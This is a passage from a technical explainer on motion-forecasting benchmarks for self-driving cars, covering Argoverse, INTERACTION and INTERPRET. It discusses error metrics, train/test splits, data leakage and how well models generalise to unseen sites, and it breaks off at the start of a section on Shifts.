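# Motion-forecasting benchmarks for autonomous driving: what the Argoverse and INTERACTION data splits show about model robustness

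## What forecasting models predict and how they are scored

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, predicts where road users will be over the next few seconds from their recent movement, usually with the help of a map. Self-driving cars need these predictions for almost every manoeuvre. Before turning left, for example, a car has to estimate whether an oncoming van will keep its speed, slow down or turn off. Researchers compare forecasting models on public benchmarks, which are collections of recorded driving with fixed test cases and an agreed measure of error. Two widely used benchmarks are Argoverse and INTERACTION, both from 2019. The meaning of a benchmark score depends on how the benchmark's makers divided the recordings between training and testing, because a low error on streets that also appear in the training data is weaker evidence of reliability than the same error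 in an unfamiliar city.

### The task

Self-driving software typically works in stages. Perception software detects objects in camera images and laser scans and tracks them over time, forecasting software predicts where they will go, and planning software then chooses the car's own path. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) criticize benchmarks for usually testing forecasting separately from the other stages. Models receive clean, curated tracks instead of the error-prone output of real perception, and the scoring is open-loop, meaning that researchers compare the predictions with a fixed recording. In closed-loop testing, the predictions guide a simulated car, and better forecasts do not always improve its driving.

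Motion-forecasting benchmarks are built from driving logs, which are recordings of a drive or a fixed site, processed into the tracks of all observed road users. Benchmark makers cut these logs into short excerpts called scenarios. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) presents 250,000 scenarios from driving in six US cities, each 11 seconds long. A model receives the first 5 seconds and has to predict the remaining 6. At ten readings a second, that makes 50 past states for a fully observed road user and 60 future positions to predict. Each state holds a position, a velocity and an orientation, and each track has a category such as vehicle, pedestrian or bus. The model also receives a high-definition (HD) map, a machine-readable map showing the boundaries of individual lanes, how the lanes connect, and where the crosswalks are. Other benchmarks use different time spans. In the challenge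 described in Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, models receive 1 second of history and predict the next 8.

Each Argoverse 2 scenario has one focal agent, the road user whose predicted path counts toward the main score. The dataset's documentation, Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting*, divides the other tracks into high-quality tracks that count in a separate multi-agent challenge, tracks that serve only as context, and fragments that may last only a few moments.

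Models predict several paths for the focal agent, each with a probability or confidence, because the same past motion can lead to different futures. A car approaching a junction in the middle lane may go straight or turn, and a single averaged path would run between the two roads, where nobody drives. The number of paths, K, is typically 6, according to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026).

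To score a model, a researcher hides the last 6 seconds of a recorded scenario, collects the model's predictions and compares them with what the road user did. Wilson and colleagues describe this use of the recording as the ability to "self-label" data. Forecasting datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of scenarios because nobody has to write out the answers by hand. The labels still contain errors, since tracking software produces them. Chang, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Argoverse*, acknowledged that they had far too many tracks to check exhaustively and that some noise remained. Better tracking would also not change the fact that a log records only one future. If a driver went straight but might easily have turned, a model gets no credit for giving turning a sensible probability, and Chang and colleagues doubted whether scoring against a single outcome was fair.

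### Measures of error

Four measures recur throughout the Argoverse literature. Write y(t) for the true position at future step t, with T as the last step, and xₖ(t) for the position on the k-th predicted path. Let b(t) be the best path, the one whose endpoint lies nearest to the true endpoint, and let p be the probability that the model gave it. Then, for one scenario:

minFDE = minₖ ‖xₖ(T) − y(T)‖ = ‖b(T) − y(T)‖

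minADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖b(t) − y(t)‖

brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

The double bars stand for straight-line distance in metres. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, is the distance between the best path's endpoint and the true endpoint. The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the distance between that path and the true one, averaged over the whole horizon. Benchmarks average each figure over all scenarios. The fourth measure, the miss rate, is the share of scenarios in which minFDE exceeds a threshold, which is 2 m for Argoverse 2.

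Suppose a model predicts two paths whose endpoints lie 1.5 m and 4 m from the true endpoint, and gives the closer one a probability of 0.3. The minFDE is 1.5 m, and the scenario does not count as a miss because one predicted endpoint falls within 2 m of the true one. The brier-minFDE is 1.5 + (1 − 0.3)² = 1.99. If the model had given the closer path a probability of 0.9, the minFDE would be the same, but the brier-minFDE would fall to 1.51.

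Papers differ in the details of these definitions. For Argoverse, Chang and colleagues define minADE as the average error of the path with the nearest endpoint, even if another path has a lower average error. Waymo takes the lowest average error over all K paths. Suppose the first path in the example is 1.2 m from the true path on average, while the second stays close to it until swerving off at the end, for an average of 1.0 m. Under the Argoverse rule minADE is 1.2 m, and under Waymo's it is 1.0 m. A survey by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the Argoverse rule in words but prints a formula that follows Waymo's.

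The brier term is open to a similar mistake. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) and *LANet* (2025), which both present forecasting models, first pick the best path and then add the penalty for its probability. The formula in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) can also be read as the minimum of the sum of the endpoint error and the penalty. If one endpoint is 1.5 m off with probability 0.1 and another is 1.6 m off with probability 0.9, the first method gives 2.31 and the second gives 1.61.

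Miss thresholds vary more widely. The first Argoverse paper mentions 1.0 m in one sentence and 2.0 m in the next, and its results use 2 m. Waymo uses a rectangle around the true endpoint, aligned with the road user's heading, instead of a single radius. The rectangle scales with the road user's initial speed, from half size below 1.4 m/s (a walking pace) to full size above 11 m/s (about 40 km/h), and increases linearly in between. A cyclist at 6.2 m/s, for example, gets a rectangle at three quarters of full size. The rectangle also changes with the prediction time, which is 3, 5 or 8 seconds. Miss rates from Waymo and Argoverse 2 therefore measure different quantities.

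The score also depends on K, the number of predicted paths considered. Wilson and colleagues ran WIMP, an earlier forecasting model, as a baseline on Argoverse 2. Its minFDE was 7.71 m for a single path and 2.90 m for the best of six.

Chang and colleagues pointed out a weakness of best-of-K scoring when they adopted it. A model with five good paths gets the same error as a model with one good path and four bad ones, although a planner may have to brake for each bad path. They added a partial check called drivable area compliance. If m of n predicted paths leave the drivable surface at some point, the score is (n − m)/n. The brier penalty is another partial check, because a model that scatters six guesses must also give the best one a high probability to keep the penalty low. The penalty adds at most 1 to the score, but it can still reorder a leaderboard. In a snapshot from December 2022,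 GANet had slightly better endpoints than BANet, with a minFDE of 1.34 m against 1.36 m. BANet ranked higher on brier-minFDE, at 1.92 against 1.96, because it had put more probability on its best paths.

Waymo instead ranks models by soft mAP (mean average precision), a measure borrowed from object detection. The scorer groups road users by what they did, such as going straight, turning left or standing still. Within each group, it goes through the predictions in order of confidence. The most confident path that ends inside a rectangle around the true endpoint counts as a hit, paths that end outside it count as false alarms, and any further paths that end inside it are ignored. The scorer then computes how precision (the share of predictions that are right) changes as recall (the share of true endpoints found) rises, summarises this curve as one number for each group and averages those numbers.

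Knoche and colleagues show that soft mAP and minFDE favour different sets of paths. minFDE improves when several paths cluster around the most likely outcome, so that one of them lands very close, whereas soft mAP improves when the paths are spread out, because a second path in the same rectangle gains nothing. They trained one model to produce a full probability distribution over future positions, then drew six endpoints from it in two ways without changing the model's weights. On Waymo's test set, the six paths chosen for soft mAP scored 0.50 on that measure (higher is better) with a minFDE of 1.33 m, while the six chosen for distance scored 0.16 with a minFDE of 1.03 m. The choice of which six paths to report can therefore change the endpoint error by 30 cm, and many reported differences between models and between datasets are no larger. Comparisons across datasets are evidence about robustness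 only if they use the same metric, K, horizon and selection rule.

All of these measures score one road user at a time, which is called marginal prediction. Joint prediction scores several together. For two interacting agents, Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* averages the pair's endpoint errors within each joint forecast, then takes the minimum over the K joint forecasts. If one joint forecast has car 1 exactly right and car 2 off by 6 m, and the other has the errors reversed, each car has a minFDE of zero when scored separately, but the pair has a minFDE of 3 m when scored jointly because neither forecast got both cars right. Marginal scores don't show whether the predicted futures are compatible, for instance whether two cars are predicted to move into the same gap.

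### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide a dataset into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, usually by making repeated small adjustments that reduce its error there. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model and to choose settings such as its size or training time. They are supposed to use the test set only for the final measurement.

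Validation scores become less reliable the more often a team uses them to choose between models, even though no model trains on the validation set. Suppose a team builds twenty equally good variants of a model, each with a true minFDE of 1.50 m. Because the validation set is finite, the measured values scatter around 1.50 m, say with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. The lowest of twenty independent measurements will on average be about 1.46 m. If the team keeps that variant and reports a 4 cm gain, the gain comes from luck with these particular scenarios and disappears on new data. In practice, the variants tend to do well and badly on the same scenarios, which makes the effect smaller, but hundreds of further trials make it larger.

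Benchmark organisers protect the test set by withholding the answers. Waymo publishes the true futures for its validation data, explicitly for use in development, but only the 1-second histories for its test data. Teams can upload predictions for scoring at most three times every 30 days. This limit slows overfitting to the test set but doesn't prevent it, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers and popular leaderboards receive many uploads. Wilson and colleagues counted more than 2,700 submissions from nearly 260 teams over three Argoverse forecasting competitions.

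Withholding the test answers protects against over-tuning, but the test set can still resemble the training set too closely, depending on how the data is split.

### Kinds of split

Argoverse 2 splits its scenarios at random, with 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for validation and test. The same junction, recorded on different days, can therefore appear in all three sets, and Wilson and colleagues note that their vehicles may have observed a particular intersection several times. Testing on a random split measures how well a model predicts new moments in familiar surroundings. That may be close to what a company needs to know if it runs robotaxis in a fixed district and has recorded every street there.

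A location split keeps whole streets, districts, sites or cities out of training, so the error indicates how well a model predicts in places it has no data on. Chang and colleagues took the training, validation and test scenarios of the first Argoverse from separate parts of the same two cities, so models were tested on new streets but with the same local driving habits. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* sets a harder task by testing models on whole cities kept out of training. Its organisers also excluded all rain and snow from the ordinary data but allowed them in the data from the new cities, so a rise in error there could come from the place, the weather or both.

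A scenario-type split withholds one kind of situation from training, such as roundabouts or near-collisions, to test whether a model can handle it without having seen examples. INTERACTION suits this kind of split because it includes both intersections and roundabouts, so a researcher can train on one and test on the other. Scenario-type splits can overlap with location splits, since withholding every roundabout also withholds the streets where they are located.

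Location and scenario-type splits deliberately create a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested on. Wang and colleagues distinguish three forms. The inputs may change, as when lanes bend in ways absent from the training data. The outputs may change, as when a larger share of drivers turn. The relation between inputs and outputs may also change, as when drivers approach the same junction in the same way but then behave differently because local drivers yield less readily. These shifts often occur together, and a single error figure cannot separate them. The third is the most troublesome for a forecasting model because the inputs may look normal.

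### Separating poor transfer from hard data

When a model's error rises on new data, the model may have learned something that does not carry over. It may also be that the new data are harder for any model. Some notation keeps the two apart. Write E(A→B) for the error of a model trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B, so that E(A→A) is its error on held-out data of the kind it trained on. Two differences are then of interest:

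raw drop = E(A→B) − E(A→A)

transfer gap = E(A→B) − E(B→B)

Neither name is standard in the field; both are shorthand adopted here. The raw drop follows one trained model from old data to new. The transfer gap stays with the new data and compares that model with one of the same design that had the benefit of training on them. Adding and subtracting E(B→B) links the two:

E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(A→B) − E(B→B)] + [E(B→B) − E(A→A)]

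The raw drop equals the transfer gap plus the difference in difficulty between the datasets. Three invented cases, in metres of minFDE, show how much the raw drop and the transfer gap can differ.

| Invented case | E(A→A) | E(B→B) | E(A→B) | Raw drop | Transfer gap | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is harder and transfer is imperfect | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
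| B is harder and transfer is perfect | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| B is easier and transfer is poor | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The first two cases have the same raw drop, but in the second, the model from A does as well on B as a model trained on B. The third case is more dangerous to misread. A model trained on B would have an error of only 0.6 m, but the model from A looks robust because its error stays at 1.0 m when it moves to B.

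"Difficulty" here depends on the model and its training data. If B is a small dataset, E(B→B) may be high because the model trained on B had too little data, and the transfer gap will then make the model trained on A look better than it is. The gap can even be negative if A is large and varied enough to train a better model for B than B's own training data can. A fair comparison therefore uses the same model design and, as far as possible, similar amounts of data.

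Often only a benchmark's organisers can compute the transfer gap. If they hold a city out of the training data entirely and keep its true futures secret, other researchers cannot train on that city, so E(B→B) remains unknown to them. They can still report the raw drop, which is the figure that matters to someone about to deploy the car there, but they cannot tell from it how much of the added error local training data would remove.

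## 2019: how Argoverse and INTERACTION were recorded and divided

Ordinary traffic contains few moments that are hard to predict. Argo AI, the self-driving company that created Argoverse, therefore searched a thousand hours of recordings from its own cars for such moments. The INTERACTION team instead chose eleven places where drivers constantly have to negotiate with each other and filmed the traffic there.

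### Selecting the Argoverse sequences

Argo AI's cars drove around Miami and Pittsburgh with two roof-mounted lidars (spinning laser scanners) with a range of up to 200 m. Chang and colleagues tracked the road users that these cars observed over 1,006 hours of driving. Turning all of this driving into test cases would have made the benchmark very easy, because at any moment most cars are parked or moving at a nearly constant velocity.

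The Argoverse team's software went through the recordings in five-second sequences and scored every track for how interesting it was. The score rose if the road user was at an intersection, in a turning lane, changing lanes, moving fast or varying its speed a lot. Turns and lane changes counted for more because they are rare. The team kept a sequence if at least two tracks scored highly enough, and the highest-scoring track that stayed visible for the full five seconds became the focal agent. Models receive the first 2 seconds (20 positions) and predict where the focal agent goes in the remaining 3 seconds (30 positions).

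About 320 of the 1,006 hours contained such behaviour, and they yielded 324,557 five-second sequences. These sequences total 451 hours, more than 320, because consecutive ones overlap by 2.5 seconds.

Because of this selection, turns and lane changes are much more common in Argoverse than on the road, so a model's average error on the benchmark can't be taken as its average error in ordinary driving. The focal agent is also always a vehicle. Pedestrians and cyclists appear only as context, so the main score doesn't measure how well a model predicts them.

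Selecting for turns and intersections doesn't guarantee that road users influence each other. In *SSL-Interactions*, Bhattacharyya, Huang and Czarnecki (2024) looked through a random subset of the data and found sequences in which the focal vehicle was alone in a large area or too far from other vehicles to be affected by them. Their filter counts two vehicles as interacting if their recorded future paths come within a set distance of each other, but ignores oncoming traffic unless the focal vehicle is turning left or waiting to do so. Of the 205,942 training sequences, 93,200 (about 45 per cent) passed. A different distance would give a different share, but in a large part of even this selected data, the driver seems to have nobody to react to.

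### Keeping districts apart

Chang and colleagues set aside roughly one eighth of each city for validation and one quarter for testing. This gave them 205,942 sequences for training, 39,472 for validation and 78,143 for testing. (These add up to 323,557, exactly 1,000 fewer than the stated total, so one of the published figures is probably a slip.)

Because the sequences overlap, a random split would have leaked test answers into the training set. For example, three consecutive sequences from one drive might cover seconds 0 to 5, 2.5 to 7.5 and 5 to 10. If the middle one is a test case, the model has to predict seconds 4.5 to 7.5. If the other two are in the training set, the model has already trained on that whole period, because the first sequence includes seconds 4.5 to 5 and the third includes the rest. Splitting by district keeps overlapping sequences in the same set. Argoverse 2 splits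 at random but avoids this particular leak because its sequences don't overlap.

The location split also prevents a model from scoring well by memorising where cars go at a particular junction, since all the test junctions are new to it. The 78,143 test sequences probably cover far fewer junctions, because the selected sequences cluster at intersections and on busy roads, such as Liberty and Penn Avenues in Pittsburgh.

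Every test street is still in Miami or Pittsburgh, and models train on data from both cities. Chang and colleagues describe the two as distinct in climate, architecture, infrastructure and behaviour. For example, Miami's roads mostly follow a north–south and east–west grid, while Pittsburgh's mostly don't, but the Argoverse training data includes both patterns. The training and test data also share the same recording cars, tracking software and style of map.

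A low test error is therefore good evidence that a model can handle new streets in these two cities, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a third city. Cities can differ a lot. Wilson and colleagues later reported, for example, that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit. Researchers could have built a harder test from the public data by training on one of the two cities in the dataset and testing on the other, but the official split didn't require it.

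### The first baselines, with and without a map

Chang and colleagues tested three simple methods on the new benchmark. The constant-velocity method projects a vehicle forward in a straight line at its average velocity over the observed 2 seconds. The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar past movements in the training set and copies what those vehicles did next. The third method is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and then generates the predicted positions.

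The team used the map to prune nearest-neighbour predictions that left the drivable area, and also as a prior. For the prior, the software finds up to ten lane centrelines that the vehicle might follow and describes its movement as a distance along a centreline and an offset to the side. The model predicts in these lane coordinates, and the software converts the result back into ordinary coordinates.

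The errors below are in metres, 3 seconds ahead. Compliance is the share of predicted paths that stay within the drivable area.

| Baseline | minFDE, one path | Compliance, one path | minFDE, best of six | Compliance, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 7.89 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 7.88 | 0.87 | 3.29 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbour, pruned | 7.62 | 0.99 | 3.19 | 0.94 |
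| Nearest neighbour, map prior | 8.12 | 0.83 | 4.02 | 0.96 |
| LSTM | 4.97 | 0.93 | – | – |
| LSTM, social features | 4.95 | 0.93 | – | – |
| LSTM, map prior | 6.45 | 0.98 | 4.19 | 0.95 |

The constant-velocity result shows that the selection worked. Straight-line forecasts missed the true endpoint by almost 8 m on average, and by more than 2 m in 83 per cent of sequences.

The map results are less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. Chang and colleagues concluded that map data can improve accuracy, and pruning with the map did, but by only 10 cm for the best of six paths. Using the map as a prior raised the endpoint error of both methods, by almost 1.5 m for the LSTM with a single path. The prior mostly helped keep predictions on the road. However, compliance fell from 0.87 to 0.83 for the nearest-neighbour method with one path, although the paper claims that the prior always improved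 it.

One likely reason for the higher errors is that a prediction tied to the wrong centreline follows the wrong road, even if the model judges the vehicle's speed well. Speed also matters a great deal over 3 seconds. The nearest-neighbour method's best-of-six error was 5.32 m when it made one prediction along each of several centrelines, and 4.02 m when it made several predictions, covering different speeds, along each of fewer centrelines.

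When Wilson and colleagues ran these baselines on Argoverse 2, the versions with a map prior again did worse, which they called surprising. They reported that learning-based methods with clever ways of encoding the map had done well in the Argoverse competitions, so the weakness probably lay in how the baselines used the map.

The social features look even less useful, since they improved the LSTM's endpoint error by only 2 cm, but they consisted only of the distances to the nearest road users ahead and behind and a count of neighbours. Bhattacharyya and colleagues later tested a stronger model on the validation sequences that passed their interaction filter. Its minFDE was 1.35 m with a component that passes information between road users and 1.52 m without it. Information about other road users therefore helps to predict a driver's path, at least when there is someone to react to and the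 model can use the information.

### The plateau from early 2020

Errors on Argoverse soon fell far below those of the 2019 baselines. When Wilson and colleagues ran the learned model WIMP on the dataset, its minFDE for the best of six paths was 1.14 m, compared with 3.19 m for the best baseline. But they also plotted all the leaderboard submissions over time and found that the lowest minFDE had barely improved since early 2020, although more and more teams, using increasingly varied methods, were reaching it.

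While minFDE plateaued, results kept improving on miss rate and probability-weighted final error, which later competitions used to rank entries. Teams had less reason to work on minFDE once it no longer decided the ranking. Some of the remaining error may also have been impossible to remove, because the tracks were noisy and only one future was recorded for each scenario. The readings weren't spaced exactly a tenth of a second apart, a problem Wilson and colleagues corrected in Argoverse 2.

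Argoverse's organisers concluded that the original task had become too easy to separate good methods. For Argoverse 2 they doubled the prediction time to 6 seconds and scored five types of road user instead of one. Results on the original task had plateaued on a fixed set of streets in two cities, and models with nearly identical errors there could still differ widely in a new city.

### Filming INTERACTION

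Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) recorded the *INTERACTION Dataset* to capture interactive driving in several driving cultures. They intended it for motion forecasting, planning, imitation learning, modelling driver behaviour and testing algorithms. Its full title describes the motion as "adversarial and cooperative", meaning that some drivers compete for the same gap while others make room.

The INTERACTION team filmed vehicles with drones and fixed traffic cameras. A camera above a roundabout can film every entry and exit at once. Software then detects the vehicles in the video and tracks them from frame to frame. The team also added semantic maps of the lanes and traffic rules.

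The INTERACTION dataset covers eleven sites: five roundabouts, three intersections without traffic lights, one intersection with traffic lights, and two places where vehicles merge or change lanes. The sites are in six cities in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria. The recordings total about 16.5 hours and cover only about 2 km of road.

Drivers at these sites must constantly work out who goes first. The recordings include near-collisions and one slight collision, which a fleet of test cars might not observe even after a long time on the road. In their 2025 survey, Shi and colleagues still single out INTERACTION for its focus on complex intersections and roundabouts.

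The dataset contains about 40,000 tracks, with an average length of 19.8 seconds according to Wilson and colleagues. That amounts to 792,000 seconds of observed movement in 59,400 seconds of recording, which gives an estimate of about 13 tracked road users in view at any moment, on stretches of road that average less than 200 m.

### Many streets or many hours

Most of the figures in this comparison come from Wilson and colleagues.

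| | Argoverse 1 | INTERACTION |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by | Sensors on test cars | Drones and traffic cameras |
| Cities | 2 | 6 |
| Length of road | 290 km | 2 km |
| Recording time | 320 hours | 16.5 hours |
| Tracks | 11.7 million | 40,000 |
| Average track | 2.48 seconds | 19.8 seconds |
| Division in the 2019 paper | By district within each city | None |

INTERACTION has about 8 hours of recording per kilometre, more than seven times Argoverse's 1.1. The comparison is rough because Chang and colleagues give Argoverse's 290 km as the length of mapped lanes. It also understates how concentrated INTERACTION is, since each site averages about 90 minutes and 3,600 tracks, whereas a test car usually passes through a junction in seconds.

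A recording shows only one future for each driver, but repeated recording at one site shows what drivers in nearly the same position do, and how often. In an invented example, 200 drivers arrive at a roundabout entry and face a gap of about 3 seconds in the circulating traffic; 120 go and 80 wait. A researcher can estimate the probability of going at 60 per cent, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If a fleet has recorded only four such drivers, the standard error is about 24 points, and the researcher can hardly distinguish a cautious population from a bold one.

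Pooling fleet data from several junctions can partly make up for this, but only if the junctions are similar. A wider entry or a hidden approach may change how drivers behave.

Zhan and colleagues object to data from sensors on cars mainly because of this lack of repetition and because the data is incomplete. Parked vans, buses and buildings block a car's view, and road users leave its range as it drives on. If a driver brakes for a cyclist hidden from the recording car by a bus, the log shows the braking but not the cyclist. A model trained on many such cases may learn that drivers sometimes brake for no reason, or may link the braking to an irrelevant detail that happened to be visible. The average Argoverse track lasts 2.48 seconds of a five-second sequence, so many of the surrounding road users are in view for less than half of it.

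Fleet data covers far more streets than drone data and shows traffic from the viewpoint a forecasting model will have in use. Fleet recordings can miss a cyclist behind a bus, but a self-driving car would miss the cyclist too. A model trained on complete views from above may rely on information it won't have on the road, and its error on drone data will then be lower than its error in real driving.

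A long recording of one site creates another problem if researchers train and test a model there. Suppose they train it on the first 80 minutes at a roundabout and test it on the last ten. The cars still enter and leave by the same lanes, so the model can do well by learning that vehicles at a certain point with a certain heading leave by one of three exits, without learning how drivers respond to a curve or a gap in traffic. The memorised exits won't help it predict where cars go at a different roundabout.

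Removing the site's coordinates isn't enough to prevent this. For their baselines without a map, Chang and colleagues shifted and rotated the tracks so that every observed path began at the same point and ended in the same direction. But a model that also receives the map can still recognise a roundabout from its shape.

Testing on sites kept out of training solves this problem, but INTERACTION has only eleven sites. Thousands of tracks from a withheld roundabout are enough to measure a model's error there precisely, but they show very little about how error varies between roundabouts. One oddly shaped site can dominate the average. Only one intersection has traffic lights, so a model tested on it can't have trained on another of the same kind. Differences between countries are also hard to separate from differences between sites. If a model trained on American roundabouts does badly on a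 German one, the cause may be German driving or that roundabout's layout.

Argoverse results are averaged over a quarter of two cities, so they depend much less on any one junction than INTERACTION results do. But Argoverse shows little about the full range of behaviour at a single place, which INTERACTION covers better.

The contrast still matters for newer data. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares Waymo's public dataset with a smaller set of recordings of robotaxi driving in one urban corridor. It describes the public data as broad but uneven across times and places, and the corridor data as more uniform.

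The 2019 INTERACTION paper didn't include a training, validation and test split. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) noted that the recordings weren't cut into segments either. Early users had to choose their own scenarios and split, so one team could test at sites that were in its training data while another tested only at new sites, and both could report an "INTERACTION score". The INTERPRET challenge later provided a common test.

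## 2020 to 2021: INTERPRET and Shifts test models in places they have not seen

The INTERPRET challenge scored forecasts on INTERACTION separately for familiar and unfamiliar sites. Zhan, Sun and two colleagues ran it from June to October 2020 as a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2021 Yandex released Shifts, a much larger test of the same kind that kept whole cities out of the training data and also checked whether models become less confident where their errors grow.

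### Familiar and new sites in INTERPRET

In the INTERPRET challenge, test cases for the regular track came from the same maps and traffic conditions as the released recordings. Test cases for the generalizability track came from new maps and conditions, and the organisers supplied the new maps. A model could therefore use the lane layout of an unfamiliar roundabout, but its training data contained no examples of cars driving there.

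NeurIPS (2020) also advertised a track on learning from little data and a "fatality-aware" track. In *INTERPRET*, the summary of a talk about the challenge, Zhan described the tracks as tests of data approximation, generalizability and fatality, with fatality tested both open-loop and closed-loop. "Data approximation" is a fair name for what the regular track measured, since a model can do well there by closely fitting the traffic at a few known sites.

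Entrants could calculate a model's raw drop from its two scores, but they could not calculate its transfer gap because they had no training data from the new sites.

The scores can still show which of two models performs better at new sites. Suppose one has a minFDE of 0.6 m in the regular track and 0.9 m in the generalizability track, while the other has 0.7 m and 0.8 m. The second is worse at the familiar sites but better at the new ones. Both models were tested on the same cases, so the difficulty of the new sites can't explain the reversal. An untrained method, such as the constant-velocity forecast, is also useful because it has no training data. Its transfer gap is therefore zero, and any rise in its error comes from the cases themselves.

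Published model comparisons on INTERACTION often leave out the second score, the one for new sites. *StarNet* (2021) lists the errors of its forecasting model, also called StarNet, beside those reported for earlier models such as TNT, ITRA and ReCoG (Mo, Xing and Lv, 2020). These figures all come from the public validation set, which is part of the released recordings. None of the models has a matching figure for the challenge's new sites, so readers cannot calculate the raw increase in error from the list. The errors below are in metres for a 3-second forecast.

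| Model | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPath | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| TNT | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| ReCoG | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| ITRA | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| StarNet | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| StarNet, joint version | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Even on familiar data, the list is only a rough ranking. The StarNet figures are for the best of three paths, whereas ReCoG, as Mo and colleagues describe it, outputs a single path. The large number of test cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the excerpts must overlap heavily. Mo and colleagues cut the recordings of ten sites into 407,554 excerpts of 10 seconds, including 90,219 for validation. The dataset has about 40,000 tracks, which last 20 seconds on average, so there are roughly ten excerpts per track.

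A model can reach a low validation error without a map. *Interpretable Goal-Based model for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Interactive Scenarios* (Ghoul, Yahiaoui and colleagues, 2023) tested models that receive only the movements of the vehicles. The best version had a minFDE of 0.57 m for the best of six paths, in the same range as the models in the list that use maps. Such a model could not use the new maps that the generalizability track provided, and its validation score does not indicate whether it would need them.

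Later editions of INTERPRET named their tracks after the prediction task: single-agent, multi-agent and conditional. In the conditional track, the model also receives the future path of one vehicle. The track names do not specify whether the test sites appear in the training data, so a score is evidence about performance in unseen places only if those sites are known to be absent from training.

### Known and new scenes on INTERACTION

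*Injecting Knowledge in Data-driven Vehicle Trajectory Predictors* (Bahari, Nejjar and Alahi, 2021) reports scores for several models outside the challenge on both known and new INTERACTION scenes. In the known-scene test, models trained on data from every site, with 20 per cent of the data held back for testing. The new-scene test used three sites excluded entirely from training: an American intersection, an American roundabout and a Chinese merging site. Models received 2.5 seconds of history and predicted the next 5 seconds.

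The team averaged the errors over three types of site (intersections, roundabouts and highways), weighting each type equally so that busy sites would not dominate. The new-scene test has only one site of each type, so each site accounts for a third of the average.

The table compares the final errors in metres. The first three methods are hand-built; two of them follow the lanes on the map, and one of those also adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Social LSTM and Social GAN are neural networks designed to model how road users react to each other. The encoder-decoder is a neural network that also receives an image of the scene. The last model, RRB, combines a lane-following forecast with a learned correction, and its figures are for the better of two predicted paths.

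| Model | Known scenes | New scenes | Raw drop | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 6.59 | 7.34 | 0.75 | 11% |
| Lane following | 6.00 | 6.62 | 0.62 | 10% |
| Lane following with leader | 5.83 | 6.55 | 0.72 | 12% |
| Social LSTM | 4.52 | 7.17 | 2.65 | 59% |
| Social GAN | 4.20 | 5.82 | 1.62 | 39% |
| Encoder-decoder | 4.05 | 6.70 | 2.65 | 65% |
| RRB | 3.68 | 5.08 | 1.40 | 38% |

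Bahari and colleagues attribute the neural networks' large drops in performance to their limited ability to generalize. The constant-velocity method learned nothing from the known scenes, but its error was still 0.75 m higher on the new ones. The three withheld sites are therefore harder to predict, at least for a straight-line forecast, and this seems to explain part of the networks' increase in error.

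Subtracting this 0.75 m from the encoder-decoder's raw drop leaves 1.90 m as a rough estimate of its transfer gap. This assumes that the new sites are harder by the same amount for a neural network as for a straight-line forecast, which may well be wrong. For instance, a straight-line forecast fails on a tightly curved roundabout, but a network that has trained on that roundabout might predict motion there accurately.

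The comparison with lane following, a simple rule with access to the map, needs no such correction. The encoder-decoder's predicted endpoints were almost 2 m more accurate than those from lane following on known scenes, but 8 cm less accurate on new ones.

The encoder-decoder network's errors were mostly in the shape of its paths. To exclude mistakes about speed, Bahari and colleagues also measured a "cross track" error by moving along the predicted path at the car's true speed and then measuring the distance to its true destination. At the new sites, this error was 3.4 m for the network and 1.87 m for lane following. Lane following chose better routes than the network but was worse at predicting speed.

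A model can also have low distance errors and still make impossible forecasts. Among the models without hand-built rules, Social GAN had the lowest final error at the new sites, yet 52 per cent of its predicted points lay off the road. Its average error rose by only 0.22 m between the two tests, compared with 0.32 m for the constant-velocity method, but its final error rose more than twice as much as the constant-velocity method's. A reader who saw only the average errors might think Social GAN was the most robust model in the table.

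RRB avoids impossible forecasts by limiting the learned correction to half the width of the road at its narrowest point. It also gives the correction less weight when the network's uncertainty about it is high. A single-path version kept every predicted point on the road at the new sites, with a final error of 6.04 m. Without the limit, the final error fell to 5.59 m, but 10 per cent of the points left the road, which would give a planner more reason to distrust the forecasts.

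Bahari and colleagues nearly measured the transfer gap. The models in the known-scene test were trained on all the sites, including the three withheld from training in the new-scene test. Their errors on held-out data from those three sites alone would have approximated E(B→B) well, but the published average covers all the sites.

Three sites is also a small sample. One of them was a merging site, and INTERACTION has only two places where vehicles merge or change lanes, so the models had a single similar site to learn from. For that third of the test, a new place was almost a new kind of situation. *CILF* (2023) and *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024) later used the dataset's site categories to study new kinds of situations.

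### Whole cities in Shifts

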